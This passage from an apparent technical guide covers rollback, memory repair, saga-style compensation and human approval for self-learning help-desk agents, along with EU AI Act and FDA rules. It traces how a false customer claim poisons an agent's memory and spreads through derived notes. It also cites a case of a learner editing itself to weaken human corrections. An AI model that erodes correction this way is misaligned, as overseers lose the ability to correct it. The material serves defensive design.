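| Messages and payments | Send a correction, or ask for the money back | The message or payment itself |

Restoring only part of a system can be worse than restoring nothing. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it got stuck on one of 82 long engineering tasks. Their software restores the files and the agent's conversation, then adds the agent's own summary of what went wrong. They also tried leaving out each of these parts, using GPT-5.4.

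| What the software restored or added | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carried on | 62.2% |
| Files, conversation and summary | 87.8% |
| Files and summary, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a summary | 51.2% |
| Conversation and summary, but not the files | 43.9% |

With the old conversation and the new files, the agent worked from outdated information about the files. Existing products allow this combination. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the coding agent Cline lets users restore the files, the task history or both. The help desk should store its memory, instructions and tools as one numbered set and restore them together. It should also record why it withdrew the later set.

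Cordon's developers tested how completely a rollback restores files, using 15 trials of scripted failures. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, typically left 73 differences after a restore, and the task could not continue in any trial. When untracked files were also deleted, 12 trials could continue, but Git still didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon had kept the failed changes in a separate copy, so it could discard them, and all 15 trials continued. A builder should therefore list everything that makes up a version, including permissions and schedules, and practise restoring it.

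### One bad lesson and its descendants

Returning the whole memory to an earlier version also deletes the good lessons learned since then. The shop can remove only the bad ones by tracing them through the sources stored with each note.

Suppose a customer with a broken vase falsely writes on Monday that someone at the shop told him it doesn't require photos for glass items. A reply agent accepts this and the refund agent pays him. An audit finds the mistake on Friday, after the learner has used it in four nightly updates.

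| Written | Entry | Derived from | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Note 12: "Fragile goods: offer a replacement first" | Old tickets | Restore it, because note 95 replaced it |
| Monday | Note 87: "Glass: no photo needed" | The vase ticket | Delete it and add a refutation |
| Tuesday | Note 91: "Customers like quick refunds for fragile goods; skip the photo" | Note 87 and Tuesday's tickets | Delete it |
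| Wednesday | Note 95: "Fragile goods: offer a replacement first; skip the photo" | Notes 12 and 91 | Delete it |
| Thursday | Refund agent's instructions: "Ask for photos, except for fragile goods" | Note 95 | Return to the previous version |

The refund agent has also paid 40 claims without photos, worth €1,600.

A search for "glass" would find only note 87. A record of each entry's author wouldn't help either, because the learner wrote all of them. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summarising can erase a claim's source while keeping its apparent authority, and that filtering by source then fails. *MemLineage* (2026) stores a graph of which entries a model derived from which, with a weight for each link. The weights are useful because the learner reads the whole memory every night, so every note since Monday technically descends from the vase ticket.

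*memorywire* (2026) compared seven procedures for cleaning a poisoned memory. Deleting entries by their recorded source did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Software that searched for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing, because the planted claims were plausible. No automatic procedure could remove a false instruction from an otherwise good entry without also destroying the rest, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person. Note 95 is this kind of entry, and the shop can repair it only because it kept note 12.

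The shop could instead restore Sunday's memory and rerun the learner without the vase ticket and the tickets it affected. This takes four extra runs, and the new notes may differ from the old ones, so they would have to pass the acceptance gate. With either method, the learner must not use the 40 refund tickets as evidence again, or it may write the same note the next night.

There is little research on how well such repairs work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and no work that reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

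### Compensating for payments and messages

The 40 refunds need compensation, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply a database method from 1987, the saga, to groups of agents. Each operation T has a matching compensation C. If operation j fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, ..., C₂, C₁

in reverse order. Suppose the help desk orders a replacement, then books a courier, then fails to update the customer's account. It would cancel the courier first and the replacement second. SagaLLM also records which operations depend on which, so that it can compensate only the affected ones.

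Chang and Geng illustrate the design with planning problems. In one, a flight delay disrupts the plans for a family dinner, and Claude 3.7 produces a new schedule that leaves the oven unattended. The case shows why software should store constraints outside the model's conversation, but it doesn't measure how often compensation succeeds.

Compensating for an action doesn't change the fact that it happened. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer had still paid twice until the refund. A shop that asks 40 customers to return their refunds may also lose more in goodwill than the €1,600 it recovers, so it would probably do better to pursue only the claims that look fraudulent.

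Mohammadi and colleagues combine compensation with prevention in Atomix, which holds back emails and other irreversible actions until a job is final. In a test on customer service for a simulated shop, they made 30 percent of tool calls fail. Agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 percent) without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes, while most other methods, including compensation alone, managed at most 7 percent. Restarting from saved checkpoints did about as well, with 16 of 30, but in a separate test it let 200 of 500 invalid emails go out. Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions both succeed. If a payment goes through and the email after it fails permanently, Atomix can only record the mismatch.

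*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that a log of the agent's own actions is not enough for recovery. The study ran each task once normally and once with a fault in which a service acted but its confirmation was lost. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5 percent of the normal runs but recovered in only 46.7 percent of the matching runs with a fault.

Blind retries recovered 42.8 percent of these cases, and a local log of actions recovered 43.9 percent. The test rules did not allow the log method to query the service about what had happened or to reverse it. Idempotency keys raised recovery only to 53.5 percent overall because just three of the 12 workflows used services that honoured them, but in those three they recovered every case. The builder should check what each outside service supports before relying on any method of undoing its effects.

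### When rollback becomes a loop

Automatic rollback is a correction loop, and it can overshoot. Suppose the alarm depends on the average of the last 250 graded tickets, or about 13 days of audits. After a rollback, that average stays low for days. A rule that rolls back one more version every night until the alarm stops could discard a dozen good versions.

The learner can also bring the fault back. If it writes the same note the night after each rollback, and the monitor takes 16 days to detect the decline, the system runs the bad version for about 16 of every 17 days, even though the rollbacks are all logged as successful.

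A system may alternate between two versions because each has a different fault. Version 40 gives wrong delivery dates, and version 41 corrects them but pays refunds the shop doesn't owe. An alarm about refunds brings back version 40, and an alarm about delivery dates brings back version 41.

An old version may also be out of date. If the shop extends its return period from 14 to 30 days on 1 October, a version from September will give customers the wrong deadline, even if it worked well at the time.

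These rules would prevent most such loops:

1. Before restoring a version, test it on the current policy and on recently audited tickets. If it fails, try the next candidate without putting it into service.
2. After restoring it, pause the learner, reset the monitor's score and wait for enough new graded tickets before acting again.
3. Block the withdrawn version and the evidence that led to it. Treat a reworded copy of the same note as the same fault.
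4. Allow one automatic rollback per fault and two a month in total.
5. When the system reaches a limit, or no version passes, keep the learner paused, withdraw the permission to pay and call a person.

Zhuang and colleagues ended a run after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. In one task, an agent that started afresh after each failure made 26 attempts without success, because it didn't keep failing on the same requirement. A system with this rule therefore also needs a limit on total attempts.

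### Where a person comes back

Irreversible actions are the clearest case for human approval, but a help desk performs too many to review them all. If the shop pays 60 refunds a day, checking each for five minutes would take five hours. If only one refund in 30 is above €200, reviewing just those takes ten minutes. Mass emails and account deletions should also require approval.

A person should approve every change to the acceptance gate or the monitor, because such a change affects all later decisions. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. If the learner's own edits gradually reduce the weight of corrections towards zero, it may keep performing well while becoming harder to correct. The argument is mainly theoretical, but requiring approval takes little effort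 because the gate should rarely change.

A person needs to step in when rollbacks repeat, because the automatic remedy has already failed. A person also needs to step in when two checks keep disagreeing, for instance when live audits show a decline but the reference set does not, because the scores alone are not enough to determine which check is right.

Software should be allowed to stop the system at any time, but after any of these events only a person should restart the part that stopped. The message to that person should describe the change, the evidence, the state the system has been left in and what will happen if they don't answer. In one condition of Li's tests, the simulated human operator never replied. Builders should test this case too, and check that the person has tools that work during an outage, as AWS's engineers had when they restored address records by hand.

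The case for automating even these decisions is that people are slow and often approve what the system suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but people who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones.

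These studies concern medical decisions, and reviewers of agent updates may do better or worse. Still, the studies suggest that having a person approve every change would add delay without much protection. Reviewers are more likely to pay attention to a few requests a week, each with evidence they can check. The shop can test its reviewers as it tests the analyser, by planting known bad changes among the requests. As in the audits, reviewers should judge each change before they see the system's verdict.

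### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. A system that handles a shop's refunds probably isn't high-risk. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every update. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

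Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't prescribe a method.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

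The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's listed fields of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

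The US Food and Drug Administration has a working procedure for approving changes in advance. A maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

- **The planned changes**, such as retraining a model on images from another type of scanner.
- **The protocol** for making each change, including the data, the tests, the criteria for passing and the way the update reaches users.
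- **An impact assessment** of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out these changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. The guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

The help desk could voluntarily adopt the same structure. Its plan might let the learner revise notes about delivery times after a test on 600 tickets, but forbid it to change who qualifies for a refund. This is hard to apply to a learner that may write any note about any subject, because the guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Before the first run, the builder would have to restrict what the learner can change.
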